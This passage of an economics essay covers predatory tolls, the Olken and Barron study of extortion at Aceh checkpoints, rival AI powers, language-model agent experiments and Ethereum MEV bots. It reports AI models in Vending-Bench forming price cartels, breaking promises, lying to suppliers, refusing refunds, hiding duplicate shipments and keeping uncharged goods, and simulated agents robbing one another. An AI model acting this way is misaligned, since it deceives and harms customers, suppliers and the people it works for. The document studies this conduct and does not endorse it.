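Complements have the opposite effect. Suppose a road carries 1 unit of traffic if travel is free, and 1 − T if each driver pays a total of T in tolls. One collector charges t, while the others together charge R. Its revenue is t(1 − R − t), which is highest at t = (1 − R)/2. If n collectors all follow this rule, each charges 1/(n + 1), and a driver who makes the whole trip pays

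n/(n + 1).

| Collectors | Toll at each | Total toll | Traffic | Joint revenue | Drivers' gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

A collector that raises its toll keeps all the extra money from drivers who still travel, but the other collectors bear part of the loss from drivers who stay at home. Each therefore charges more than would maximize the collectors' combined earnings. This is double marginalization, which also arose when the Salvadoran gang and the distributor each added a markup. With five collectors, drivers lose almost everything they would have gained from the road, and the collectors together earn little more than half of what a single collector would.

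The algebra is the same as for Cournot's sellers, with tolls in place of quantities. Cournot analysed this case too, and Amir and Gama (2025), in *On Cournot's theory of oligopoly with perfect complements*, note that several studies have treated it as the mirror image of his better-known model, though the match depends on a special assumption. In this example, toll collectors need exactly as much patience to sustain a cartel as the same number of sellers would, but drivers should be better off if their cartel lasts.

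New collectors also have a reason to join the chain. A third collector would earn about 0.06 but reduce the collectors' joint revenue from 0.22 to 0.19. It only needs to be able to block the road and doesn't have to build or maintain any of it. *Tolling the Rhine in 1254* (Gardner, Gaston and Masson, 2002) applies the same model to the Rhine, where 79 places along the river and its tributaries served as toll stations at some time between 800 and 1800.

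### Counting payments from inside the truck

Separatists in Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, fought a civil war against the Indonesian government for 30 years. After a peace agreement in August 2005, the government withdrew 31,690 of the 55,480 soldiers and police stationed there. Many of them had been running checkpoints where they took money from truck drivers.

*The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009) used the withdrawal to test the toll model. Between November 2005 and July 2006, local surveyors posed as drivers' assistants on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments. Direct observation mattered because drivers interviewed after their trips reported paying more than twice what the surveyors had seen. Drivers received a fixed sum for expenses and kept whatever they didn't spend, so they had a reason to pay as little as possible and to exaggerate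 the payments to their employers.

Illegal payments averaged about $40 a trip, or 13 percent of its cost, which was more than the driver and assistant earned. At a typical checkpoint, the driver handed over the equivalent of $0.55 to $1.10 in cash or cigarettes and drove on. A driver who refused risked a beating, a long delay or a ticket that meant days in court. Officers mentioned an actual traffic violation in only 21 of 5,387 payments, so the payments were closer to extortion than to bribery.

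### What happened when checkpoints closed

The main evidence comes from the 637-kilometre road between Meulaboh, on Aceh's west coast, and Medan, in the neighbouring province of North Sumatra. The number of checkpoints on the Aceh part of the road fell from about 31 per trip to 2.5 during the survey. North Sumatra kept its troops and its 12 or so checkpoints, so a change in what those checkpoints charged probably came from the closures in Aceh.

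The remaining collectors raised their charges. For each 1 percent fall in the number of checkpoints on the whole route, the average payment at a North Sumatran checkpoint rose by 0.55 to 0.79 percent, depending on the method. Total payments in North Sumatra, including those at weigh stations, rose by 0.64 to 1.11 percent. Some of these estimates use a second road, from Banda Aceh to Medan, to account for other changes over time.

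Drivers on the two roads reported stopping at an average of 90 checkpoints before the withdrawal and 18 afterwards, a fall of 80 percent. Using the lowest of the estimates, Olken and Barron calculate that total checkpoint payments fell by only 51 percent, because higher charges offset more than a third of the potential saving.

These results rule out fixed charges, but they don't clearly show that collectors acted separately. A central authority would keep the total toll constant, so the payment at each checkpoint would rise by 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in the number of checkpoints. Most of the estimates are too imprecise to exclude this. With so many checkpoints, separate collectors and a central authority are also hard to tell apart in theory. In the linear example above, going from 42 separate collectors to 15 would raise each toll by about 0.96 percent for each 1 percent fall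 in their number.

Comparing districts gives better evidence. Troops left different districts at different times, so Olken and Barron could compare the cost of crossing each district within the same trip. The cost of crossing a district fell by about 0.6 percent for each 1 percent fall in the number of checkpoints there. This suggests that collectors set their charges separately, because a total charge set by a district commander would not change when checkpoints closed. Estimates based only on troop numbers are much less precise.

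The simple model also doesn't easily explain why the tolls were so low. In the model, 20 separate collectors would keep raising tolls until another 1 percent increase in the total would reduce traffic by 20 percent. Truck drivers were probably far less sensitive to tolls than that. *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron 2007), an earlier version of the paper, estimates from studies of fuel demand that halving checkpoint payments increased traffic by only about 1.2 percent.

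Olken and Barron suggest that collectors also feared a political backlash that would close all the checkpoints. A backlash would work much like lost traffic, since a collector who charged too much would keep the money but put everyone's takings at risk. The fear was reasonable, since about two weeks after a press conference on the early results in April 2006, the number of checkpoints in Aceh dropped by more than a quarter, and police raided one of them. Only the loss of traffic would restrain collectors that nobody could shut down, and they could charge far more if their customers depended on the road as much as these drivers did.

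### Guns, destinations and cargo

Officers also adjusted their charges to each driver and situation. Payments were about 17 percent higher when an officer had a visible gun, and about 5 percent higher for each additional officer present. A gun at the next checkpoint did not affect the payment, so drivers were probably responding to the officer in front of them rather than paying for security in a dangerous area.

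When drivers and officers bargain, officers at later checkpoints can get more. Suppose a completed trip is worth 1 to the driver, and each officer can get 20 percent of whatever the driver still stands to gain. At the last checkpoint, the driver is about to earn 1 and pays 0.20. At the one before it, the driver expects to keep only 0.80, so that officer gets 0.16. On the Meulaboh road, payments rose by about 16 percent from the beginning of a trip to the end. Olken and Barron compared the same checkpoints on trips in both directions, so the rise was not due to officers near one city demanding more. They found no clear pattern on the Banda Aceh road, perhaps because officers there could not tell which trucks were stopping at cities along the way.

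Under this kind of bargaining, five officers would together take 67 percent of the trip's value, while one officer with the same bargaining power as each of them would take 20 percent. A merger would therefore help the driver a great deal, unless it made the collector strong enough to demand more than 67 percent.

Officers charged more for valuable cargo and less for very old trucks. Drivers carrying steel, which was often of doubtful legality, paid almost 50% more. The most elaborate scheme was at the Gebang weigh station, where drivers of overweight trucks paid to pass. A driver who had arranged nothing beforehand paid about $18.50, plus $1.20 for every ton beyond the first ten tons overweight. Before leaving Medan, a driver could instead buy a dated coupon from a criminal organization for about $16.30, and then pay $5.50 at Gebang whatever the truck weighed.

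Drivers were thus choosing between two-part tariffs, which combine a fixed fee with a per-unit charge, much like mobile phone plans. Olken and Barron estimate that the coupon saved money for trucks more than 16 tons overweight. (The rounded prices here put the figure nearer 13.) The coupon made each extra ton free for the driver, but road damage rises with the fourth power of a truck's weight, so the extra weight harmed other road users. Officials and criminals had to cooperate to run this pricing system, and they managed to do so even though courts would not have enforced any of their arrangements.

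### Why officers didn't take the trucks

The toll result holds under coercion because it does not depend on secure property. Drivers were paying armed men to let them pass, and a court would not have helped them. The result requires only that people travel less when the total toll rises and that collectors set their charges separately. A driver can respond to extortion by not making the trip, just as a customer can respond to a high price by not buying bread.

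But the result also assumes that collectors want a toll rather than the whole cargo. In the 2007 version of the model, a truck that fails to pay loses its goods, but they are worth nothing to the officer who confiscates them. In reality, more than half the loads were worth over $600 a ton, so ten tons would typically be worth at least $6,000. A checkpoint on the Meulaboh road took about 84 cents per truck, and roughly 800 trucks used the road each month, so stealing one such load would bring in about as much as nine months of tolls. Hijackers did steal cargo from firms that failed to pay a criminal organization for protection.

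Officers may have held back partly because they expected the trucks to return. Drivers who made more trips per month paid less at each checkpoint, which fits this explanation. But soldiers who were about to leave should then have charged more, and Olken and Barron found no sign that they did. Unlike the FDLR rebels in Congo, who turned to plunder when they lost their villages, the departing Indonesian soldiers still belonged to an army that could punish them. The state may therefore have prevented worse extortion even though it failed to stop the tolls.

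### When a merger would help people between AI powers

People could be in the truck driver's position if rival AI systems controlled different things people needed. A hospital might depend on one system for electricity, another for computing capacity and a third for its network connection. If its demand for all three together follows the same line as before, three separate systems would charge a total of 0.75, and the hospital would gain about 0.03. One system controlling all three would charge 0.50, and the hospital would gain 0.125, about four times as much.

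A merger makes the hospital better off if it needs both systems at once, and worse off if the systems are alternatives. Suppose the hospital needs only electricity and computing, and two systems compete on price to supply each. The total charge is then close to zero. If the two electricity suppliers merge, it rises to 0.50. If the two computing suppliers also merge, it rises to 0.67. If the two resulting monopolists then merge with each other, it falls back to 0.50.

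The same reasoning applies to breaking up a dominant power. Splitting it into an electricity monopolist and a computing monopolist would make the world more multipolar but raise the total charge. The charge would fall if the power were instead split into two systems that could each supply both, provided they competed. Olken and Barron similarly warn that removing the people at the top of a corrupt system can raise bribes if the same number of collectors remain and stop coordinating.

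Predators may sometimes merge without encouragement, because merging benefits them too. Olken and Barron found that truck drivers on the road between Jakarta and Bandung, elsewhere in Indonesia, mostly made routine monthly payments to police officials and affiliated criminal organizations, and paid little at checkpoints. They suggest that officials there may have centralized collection to avoid double marginalization.

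How much people gain from such a merger also depends on what the predators know. If collectors knew exactly what each trip was worth and charged that amount, every worthwhile trip would take place, but drivers would gain nothing. Five collectors would divide what one would have taken, so merging them would not help drivers. Officers in Aceh had to guess a trip's worth from the cargo and the age of the truck, but AI systems that could read their victims' accounts might not have to.

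A merger also does little for people who can't cut back. A driver can cancel a trip, but a hospital can't go without electricity for long. If the hospital needed the same amount at any price it could afford, even a single collector would raise the charge to the most the hospital could pay. Having its own generator would protect the hospital better than a merger, because it could refuse to pay more than the cost of running the generator, as long as none of the AI systems could seize the generator or cut off its fuel.

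## Language-model agents that can rob or trade

Since 2024, researchers have offered language-model agents, usually in small simulated economies, choices similar to those the human predators faced in Congo, El Salvador and Aceh. These agents are programs in which an AI model trained on text chooses each action.

Theft, breach of agreement and collusion are easy to confuse in these experiments, but they affect third parties differently. A thief takes something its owner never agreed to give up, while an agent that breaches an agreement fails to do something another party relied on. Colluding agents may respect all property and keep every promise to each other while their customers pay more. Breaking a promise to keep prices high can therefore help customers. Most of the experiments provide no evidence about theft, because their software gives agents no way to take what another agent holds.

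### Robbery, then a single ruler

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which nine agents could farm, offer a trade, donate or rob each day. All nine ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. A day's farming on 10 units of land produced 5 units of food on average, so agents didn't need to rob to eat.

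The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. Strength helped only a little in a fight. An agent two standard deviations stronger than its opponent would win about 60 percent of the time. A victim that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate. It could not refuse the robber's later demands, and it expected protection from other robbers in return. If the robber later conceded to someone else, its subordinates went with it.

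In one run with the standard settings, more than 60 percent of early actions were robberies, and every agent had submitted to a single ruler by day 21. The other three standard runs also ended with one ruler. Dai and colleagues report average shares of all actions over 85 runs, including runs with altered settings:

| Action | Before a single ruler | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
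| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Accepted trades | 4.4% | 6.8% |

No agent ever donated anything. Agents made more trade offers under a ruler, but still rejected about 70 percent of them.

Dai and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people would submit to an absolute ruler to escape a war of all against all. But the rules of the simulation made a single ruler very likely. Submission was permanent, so the number of independent agents could never rise, and it would eventually fall to one as long as agents kept robbing each other and sometimes conceded. Resisted robberies also fell partly because subordinates could not refuse their superiors.

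Dai and colleagues also used prompts to make the agents greedy. They gave each agent scores for aggressiveness and covetousness, described it as self-centered, and told it that it was "not restrained by any ethical considerations". They instructed agents with less than 1 unit of food to rob, and they promised higher status for successful robbery but not for farming. The early robberies are therefore weak evidence that the model was inclined to steal.

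The scores made little difference to what agents did. One possible reason is that the prompt gave covetousness a range of 1.1 to 1.6, while the paper's distribution is so wide that only about 4 percent of scores would fall in that range.

Technical settings mattered more. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its more probable responses, agents did nothing but rob and resist. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events. With only one day's memory, they took more than 90 days on average to reach a single ruler, and sometimes never did. Wiping an agent's memory whenever its status changed raised the average time to reach a single ruler from 21 days to 36.

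### Taking by majority vote

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm let newer models pass laws, which gave them a different way to take from each other. Five agents shared a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needed 7 fish a round. They wrote laws as short computer programs, previewed the effects, and voted. A law could limit catches, move savings from one agent to another, or exile a member. Rehm tested eight models, running each five times in every setting.

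When the lake could feed everyone, 75 percent of runs lasted all 12 rounds without starvation if the agents could pass laws, compared with 52.5 percent if they could not. This difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the harshest setting, the sustainable catch fell to 28 fish a round, while the five agents needed 35. Exiling one agent would have reduced the need to 28, but only one run in 40 avoided starvation.

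Agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it. Across all settings, laws whose preview named a victim made up 16.9 percent of proposals, and only 1.6 percent of them passed. The result depended heavily on how the ballot presented the law, so it may not reflect respect for other members. When Rehm replayed votes on a law that removed a member, it passed 8 percent of the time if the preview named the victim and 55 percent if the removal would happen only in a future crisis. In another test, a single sentence of framing raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent.

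The agents were also much less willing to support exile when they would be the ones exiled. Qwen 3.5 122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, voted for exile laws it had proposed 85 percent of the time when the preview named another agent and 3 percent of the time when the preview named Qwen. Every member of the fishery had a vote, so an agent drafting a harsh rule had to consider that the rule might be applied to it. People caught between AI powers might have no vote, and a rule that applied only to people would pose no such risk to the systems voting on it.

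Extra resources helped more than a stronger government. When Rehm gave the community a treasury of 100 units, agents almost stopped proposing exile, and 11 runs in 40 avoided starvation. The treasury was enough to cover a shortfall of 7 fish a round for all 12 rounds, but agents still had to pass a law to distribute it. When one agent could instead pass laws alone, only six runs avoided starvation.

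### Who would do the punishing

Rival AI systems could in principle protect people by punishing each other's thefts, but punishing uses up resources, and each rival would prefer to leave it to another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem with seven agents over 15 rounds. In each round, agents received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents, so a contributor got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it put in.

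Agents also chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to take three away from another member, or spend one to give another member one. These results are for some of the models:

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
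| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |

Free riders here are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. They only kept their own tokens, which is not stealing, and they broke no promises because agents could not communicate.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than traditional language models. o1-mini fits this conclusion well, but o3-mini at its medium setting always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode. The o1-preview figures come from a single run. All the tests took place in early 2025, so the results may not apply to current models.

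Even the cooperative models rarely punished anyone. People in a comparable experiment punished about 1.7 times for every reward they gave, whereas DeepSeek-V3 punished once for every 20 rewards and GPT-4o hardly ever did. A punishment destroys four tokens, while a reward only moves one between agents. Agents that readily join a group with sanctions may therefore still be unwilling to spend tokens on deterrence, especially if the victim is an outsider.

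The Congolese villages also raise the question of how agents behave after an enforcer leaves. According to *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), earlier studies let enforcement emerge among agents but did not withdraw it during a run. The paper's simulation concerns traffic rules rather than property. On the first day, agents fled a burning café while officers at some crossings told them to wait. Agents running on GPT-4o obeyed the officers 94 percent of the time, but took 65 percent of their opportunities to break the rules when the nearest officer was more than 12 tiles away.

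On the second day, commuters broke the rules only 4 to 9 percent of the time, about as often as in a version that never had officers. But the fire was out by then, so they had little reason to break them. Yehia and colleagues had also built the agents to obey the rules unless an emergency justified breaking them. Without that safeguard, the share who copied jaywalkers rose from 4 to 39 percent. A test closer to the Congo case would remove the police while the agents could still gain by stealing.

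### Cartels and broken promises

Experiments on collusion usually assume that property is secure. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Syrnikov and colleagues simulated Cournot markets in which sellers can collude by dividing up the products. Suppose two sellers each offer two products, and each product has the demand curve from the first Cournot example. If they compete on both products, the price is 33.3 and each seller earns 2,222 in total. If each sells only one product and leaves the other to its rival, the price rises to 50 and each earns 2,500.

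Syrnikov and colleagues compared markets with no rules against collusion, markets where the prompt forbade it, and markets where software monitored the agents and applied penalties during the run. Enforcement reduced market division compared with both other conditions. This supports the view that agents respond more to penalties than to written rules. However, the experimenters had in effect supplied a state, because the enforcing software stood outside the market and the agents could not disable it.

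Agents have more freedom in the simulations run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year, trying to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. They can make and break promises, but the published descriptions mention no way to seize a rival's money or stock.

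A July 2026 round included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed a price floor of $2.15 for drinks that each model bought for $1.50. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

If customers split evenly between three machines at $2.15, each machine earns about 22 cents per customer at the location. If one machine undercuts the others and all the customers go to it, it earns 64 cents per customer, nearly three times as much. In the Cournot cartel, cheating raised a seller's profit by only about an eighth. If a breach starts a price war that eliminates all profit, three sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep to the price floor. Even very patient sellers have no reason to keep to it at the end of the year, when there are no later sales to lose.

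Sol's breach hurt its rivals but slightly helped customers. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The models knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

Andon Labs' September report, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), covers four Arena games between those three models, and no model colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. GPT-6 Sol finished with $10,530 on average, Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. Together they earned more than the July models, though that may only be because newer models run the business better.

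Earlier Anthropic models had also varied a lot in how much they colluded. In February, according to Futurism, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less price-fixing by Opus 4.8 than by its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) then found more collusion by Fable 5, which formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. The rewards for collusion probably changed much less than the models' behavior did, so how developers train a model seems to matter a great deal. A third party can't infer from the number of sellers alone whether they will collude.

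The September models also showed that sellers who refuse to collude may still cheat. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its previous supplier by about 0.79 and gave a new supplier the results as the real prices, to get a better offer. It also refused refunds to customers. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

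Keeping goods that were never charged for is probably the closest of these to theft, although the suppliers sent the goods themselves. Refusing a refund is more like a breach of contract, which price competition does little to prevent.

### What a toy economy can show

The rules of a simulation can change its results as much as the choice of model does. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) kept four buyers and four sellers, with their values and costs, fixed and changed only how they traded. They achieved 88.6 percent of the possible gains from trade when a central system collected bids and matched traders, but 56.4 percent when they bargained in random pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100 percent with central matching and 35.2 percent when agents arrived one at a time and could accept or post offers.

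The rules also determined who benefited. Buyers received 83.7 percent of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3 percent when buyers posted them. This was a simple market without force, so the rules on robbery and submission probably shaped the results of *Artificial Leviathan* at least as much. If subordinates had been able to leave, for example, several small powers might have ended up competing for followers.

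In all these simulations, the software also acts as a state that no agent can overthrow, because it records who owns what and carries out only permitted actions. Even robbery in *Artificial Leviathan* was a permitted action with fixed odds. A powerful AI system in the real world could look for actions nobody had planned for, such as altering the ownership records.

Lee, Bu and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that a valid society of AI agents needs individual goals, shared rules, autonomy and a large population, and that existing systems have only some of these. Three vending machines are too few to show how a whole economy would behave. But requiring shared rules is less suited to studying rival powers, because the problem is that they might share no rules.

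It is also unclear whether models treat a simulation as real. An agent that starves in one loses nothing outside it, and language models are trained on many stories about robbers, tyrants and price-fixers. A capable model might be more ruthless than usual if it treats the simulation as a game, or better behaved if it treats it as a test. The vending results are more informative than the 2024 robberies in one respect, because Andon Labs asked the models to make money and the models lied without being told to.

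The experiments also don't test how strong agents treat a much weaker one that owns something valuable, which is the relationship that matters most for people. The agents in *Artificial Leviathan* were close to equals, and every member of Rehm's fishery could vote. Vending-Bench has customers and suppliers, but its agents can't rob them. A more relevant test would let several strong agents take from the weak one, and would vary the number of strong agents and whether the weak one could leave.

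Raising the stakes would not by itself show whether AI models would rather take goods than buy them when no state enforces property rights. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and compete to make the most profit with real money. Early results are modest, and one business, Same Day Funeral Programs, has made two sales and lost $503. These businesses operate in a world with banks, courts and police, so they can only show how models compete under a state.

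## Trading bots on Ethereum and property enforced by code

Ethereum, a public network for recording and trading digital assets, has some features the simulations lacked. Its trading bots compete for real money, software protects each bot's assets, and courts rarely get involved. Ordinary people trade alongside the bots, and what these people gain or lose gives some indication of how rivalry between automated systems affects third parties.

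### How the ledger protects ownership

A blockchain such as Ethereum is a ledger that many computers copy and update together. Each Ethereum account has a private key, a long secret number. The owner moves assets by signing an instruction, called a transaction, with this key. Computers across the network reject the transaction if the signature is invalid or the balance is too low. Accounts can also belong to smart contracts, programs that hold assets and release them under fixed rules. The exchange Uniswap is made up of such programs.

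The computers must also agree on the order of transactions, because otherwise an owner could spend the same money twice. Miners set the order until 2022, when validators took over. Each validator's operator puts down a deposit in ether, Ethereum's currency. In each 12-second slot, one validator proposes the next block, which is an ordered list of transactions. The validator can't forge anyone's signature, but it can choose which transactions to include and in what order.

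*Boost+* (2026) defines maximal extractable value, or MEV, as what block producers can obtain by including, excluding or reordering transactions. These choices are worth money because many transactions wait in a public queue where anyone can read them.

Suppose an exchange holds 100 tokens and $7,200, charges no fees, and sets its prices so that tokens multiplied by dollars always equals 720,000. A trader who buys 10 tokens leaves 90, so the exchange must then hold $8,000, and the trader pays $800. If a bot detects the order in the queue and buys 10 tokens first, the bot pays $800 instead. The trader's purchase then takes the exchange from 90 tokens to 80 and costs $1,000. The bot then sells its 10 tokens back for $1,000.

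The bot has gained $200, the same amount the trader overpaid. This is called a sandwich. Traders can protect themselves by stating the worst price they will accept, but a tight limit makes the order fail if the price moves for other reasons. Under the ledger's rules, nobody stole anything, because each trade had a valid signature and the trader's limit allowed a price of $1,000.

### Bots bidding against each other

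Many bots can spot the same opportunity for a sandwich attack, but only one can get the best position. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) describes "priority gas auctions", in which bots kept raising the fees they offered miners to have their transactions placed first.

In the example, the trader pays $1,000 however many bots compete. A lone bot keeps the whole $200. If a second bot could make $150 from the same order, the first has to bid just over $150 and keeps about $50. If many bots are equally capable, the bids approach $200 and nearly all the gain goes to whoever orders the transactions.

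This kind of rivalry also favors the bots that take the most. A bot that took only $100 from the trader could not afford to bid more than $100, so a bot that took $200 would outbid it. Bakers compete for customers by charging them less, but the bots compete for the miner and have no need to win over the trader.

*Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (Robinson and Konstantopoulos, 2020) describes an attempt to rescue someone else's money from these bots. A Uniswap user had mistakenly sent tokens to a place where anyone who called a particular function could collect them. The tokens had sat there unnoticed for about eight hours. Dan Robinson, a researcher at the investment firm Paradigm, realized that trying to collect them would reveal the opportunity to the bots.

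Most bots looked for specific types of trade, but Robinson and Konstantopoulos feared a "generalized frontrunner", which could copy any profitable transaction in the queue and replace the sender's address with its own. They disguised the rescue with custom contracts, but a bot took the money anyway. The ledger's rules gave the tokens to whoever claimed them first, even though everyone involved knew who owned them.

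### Who receives the money now

Most validators now use MEV-Boost, software that the research company Flashbots introduced in 2022. Bots send bundles of transactions, with bids attached, to specialists called builders. Builders assemble complete blocks and bid for the slot, and the validator takes the highest bid. This moved much of the bidding out of the public queue. It also let small validators earn money from MEV without finding the opportunities themselves, but it gave ordinary traders no share.

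A survey of the field, *SoK* (2026), cites an estimate that validators kept about 90 percent of the profits and builders the rest. This makes sense, since a validator has a monopoly over its slot and builders have to compete for it. But there are few builders. One study cited in the survey found that two builders produced over 85 percent of blocks, and another found that three produced about 80 percent between October 2023 and March 2024.

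Validators may receive less than the 90 percent figure suggests. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) examined bots that profit from price differences between Ethereum and conventional cryptocurrency exchanges. Two of them, run by the trading firms SCP and Wintermute, kept only 10 to 15 percent of their revenue and passed the rest to the firms' own builders, which kept a sizable share instead of bidding it all to validators. Earlier studies had missed the profit that such firms made through their bots.

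The same study found strong evidence that builders had exclusive deals with some sources of valuable orders and paid them rebates. One source was Banana Gun, a trading service on the messaging app Telegram. Competition for orders can therefore return money to traders, but only if the service passes on the rebates.

### When the bots have to pay the trader

Some newer designs make the bots bid for the trader's permission. *SoK* (2025), a survey of Ethereum's auction systems, describes MEV-Share, another Flashbots project, which sends orders to builders without putting them in the public queue. Bots see only part of each order and bid to trade immediately after it. The trader receives part of the winning bid.

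In the earlier example, the trader's $800 purchase pushes the exchange's price above the initial $72. If tokens still cost $72 elsewhere, a bot can buy 10 for $720 and sell them to the exchange for $800, making $80. Bots competing for this opportunity would bid close to $80. If the trader received the full $80, the 10 tokens would cost a net $720, the same as elsewhere.

A bot that sandwiches the order can collect this $80 as well as its $200, so the possible outcomes are:

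| | Trader's net cost | Bots keep | Validator receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bot, no bidding | $1,000 | $280 | $0 |
| Many equal bots, bids go to the validator | $1,000 | $0 | $280 |
| Many equal bots, hidden order, bids go to the trader | $720 | $0 | $0 |

The bots are equally selfish in all three cases, but their rivalry helps the trader only when the trader controls what they are bidding for. Similarly, people living among rival AI systems would gain from more bidders for their land or energy if the bidders had to pay them, but not if the bidders could pay someone else for access.

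Hidden orders depend on somebody keeping them secret, because a builder that could read an order could sandwich it. Traders who avoid the public queue therefore rely on an intermediary's honesty, or on its fear of losing business.

### Twenty-five million dollars in twelve seconds

MEV-Boost also relies on intermediaries, called relays, because neither side of a block sale can safely deliver first. A validator that saw a block's contents before committing to it could copy the profitable trades for itself, and a builder that was sure of the sale before delivering might deliver nothing. The relay holds the block and releases its contents only after the validator has committed to it, which is part of what a court does when it enforces contracts.

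In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, exploited a flaw in this arrangement. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how they used eight bait transactions to attract sandwich bots, read a block's contents before it was final, and substituted their own transactions. Prosecutors put the bots' losses at about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds. In one example from the trial, a bot traded $2.3 million in digital dollars for tokens worth $8.25.

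Prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024 on charges of wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, prosecutors argued that the brothers had deceived the bots by turning a bait purchase into a sale, and had deceived the relay with an invalid signature.

The defence replied that this was a legitimate trading strategy and that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of trades. It cited Avraham Eisenberg, who had borrowed millions from a trading service called Mango Markets against nearly worthless collateral. A judge acquitted Eisenberg of fraud in 2025, partly because the service had no terms forbidding what he did.

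The brothers' trial ended in a mistrial in November 2025 because the jury could not agree on a verdict. DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared* describes a courtroom argument over whether the brothers could be guilty without knowing their actions were illegal. The DeFi Education Fund, which advocates for decentralized finance, then proposed a brief supporting acquittal.

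On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges and closed the case, so there will be no retrial. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. Clarke found that the relay had never checked the false data, which therefore "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She also described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

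The acquittal does not make such schemes legal. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke as saying the question was not whether the conduct was right, or even whether it violated "uncharged crimes". But the acquittal leaves a gap in protection. The software accepted the transfers because they followed its rules, and the court found no fraud partly because the market had no other rules. The brothers still faced two and a half years of prosecution, which someone choosing between buying and taking would count as a penalty even if it ended in acquittal.

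The victims in this case were themselves bots that profited at ordinary traders' expense. In the model by Anderlini and colleagues, a predator that robs thieves can protect the thieves' victims by making theft unprofitable. That probably didn't happen here, because developers soon fixed the flaw and sandwiching remained profitable.

### Making theft impossible

Two decades before the first blockchain, the computer scientist Mark Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler had the more ambitious idea that software could make theft impossible. Legal systems try to catch and punish thieves, but a computing system can simply have no operation for stealing. In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), they wrote that programs in such a system "could no more steal than human entities can travel faster than ...".

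The main technique is encapsulation, which prevents one program from reading or altering another's contents. Their companion paper, *Markets and Computation* (1988), compares encapsulation to property rights. A program can gain access to another only if it created that program, received access from its own creator, or got access in a message from a program that already had it. Processor time and memory also have owners, who charge programs for using them.

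Miller and Drexler expected these rules to change what competition rewards. Animals can eat each other, so they evolve what the paper calls teeth and armor, and trees build huge trunks just to get above their neighbours. A program that can't seize anything has to offer something in exchange, so rivals compete to be useful. In this version of the market analogy, the computer's design, rather than the state, enforces property rights.

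They recognized that a program could still commit fraud by selling something worthless under false pretences. They hoped that wary buyers, reputation agencies and unforgeable trademarks would drive out most fraud. That is harder on Ethereum because anyone can abandon an account with a bad reputation and open a new one.

Miller and Drexler also noted in 1988 that nobody had found a secure way to run a currency between machines that distrust each other without a trusted bank. Blockchains now provide one, but only by giving somebody the power to order transactions. Miller and Drexler had warned that protections work only against programs running on top of them, and that code at a lower level can ignore the rules and "wreak havoc". Validators have a limited form of that lower-level power. They can't empty an account, but their control over ordering has let them capture much of the profit from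 MEV.

### What code cannot hold

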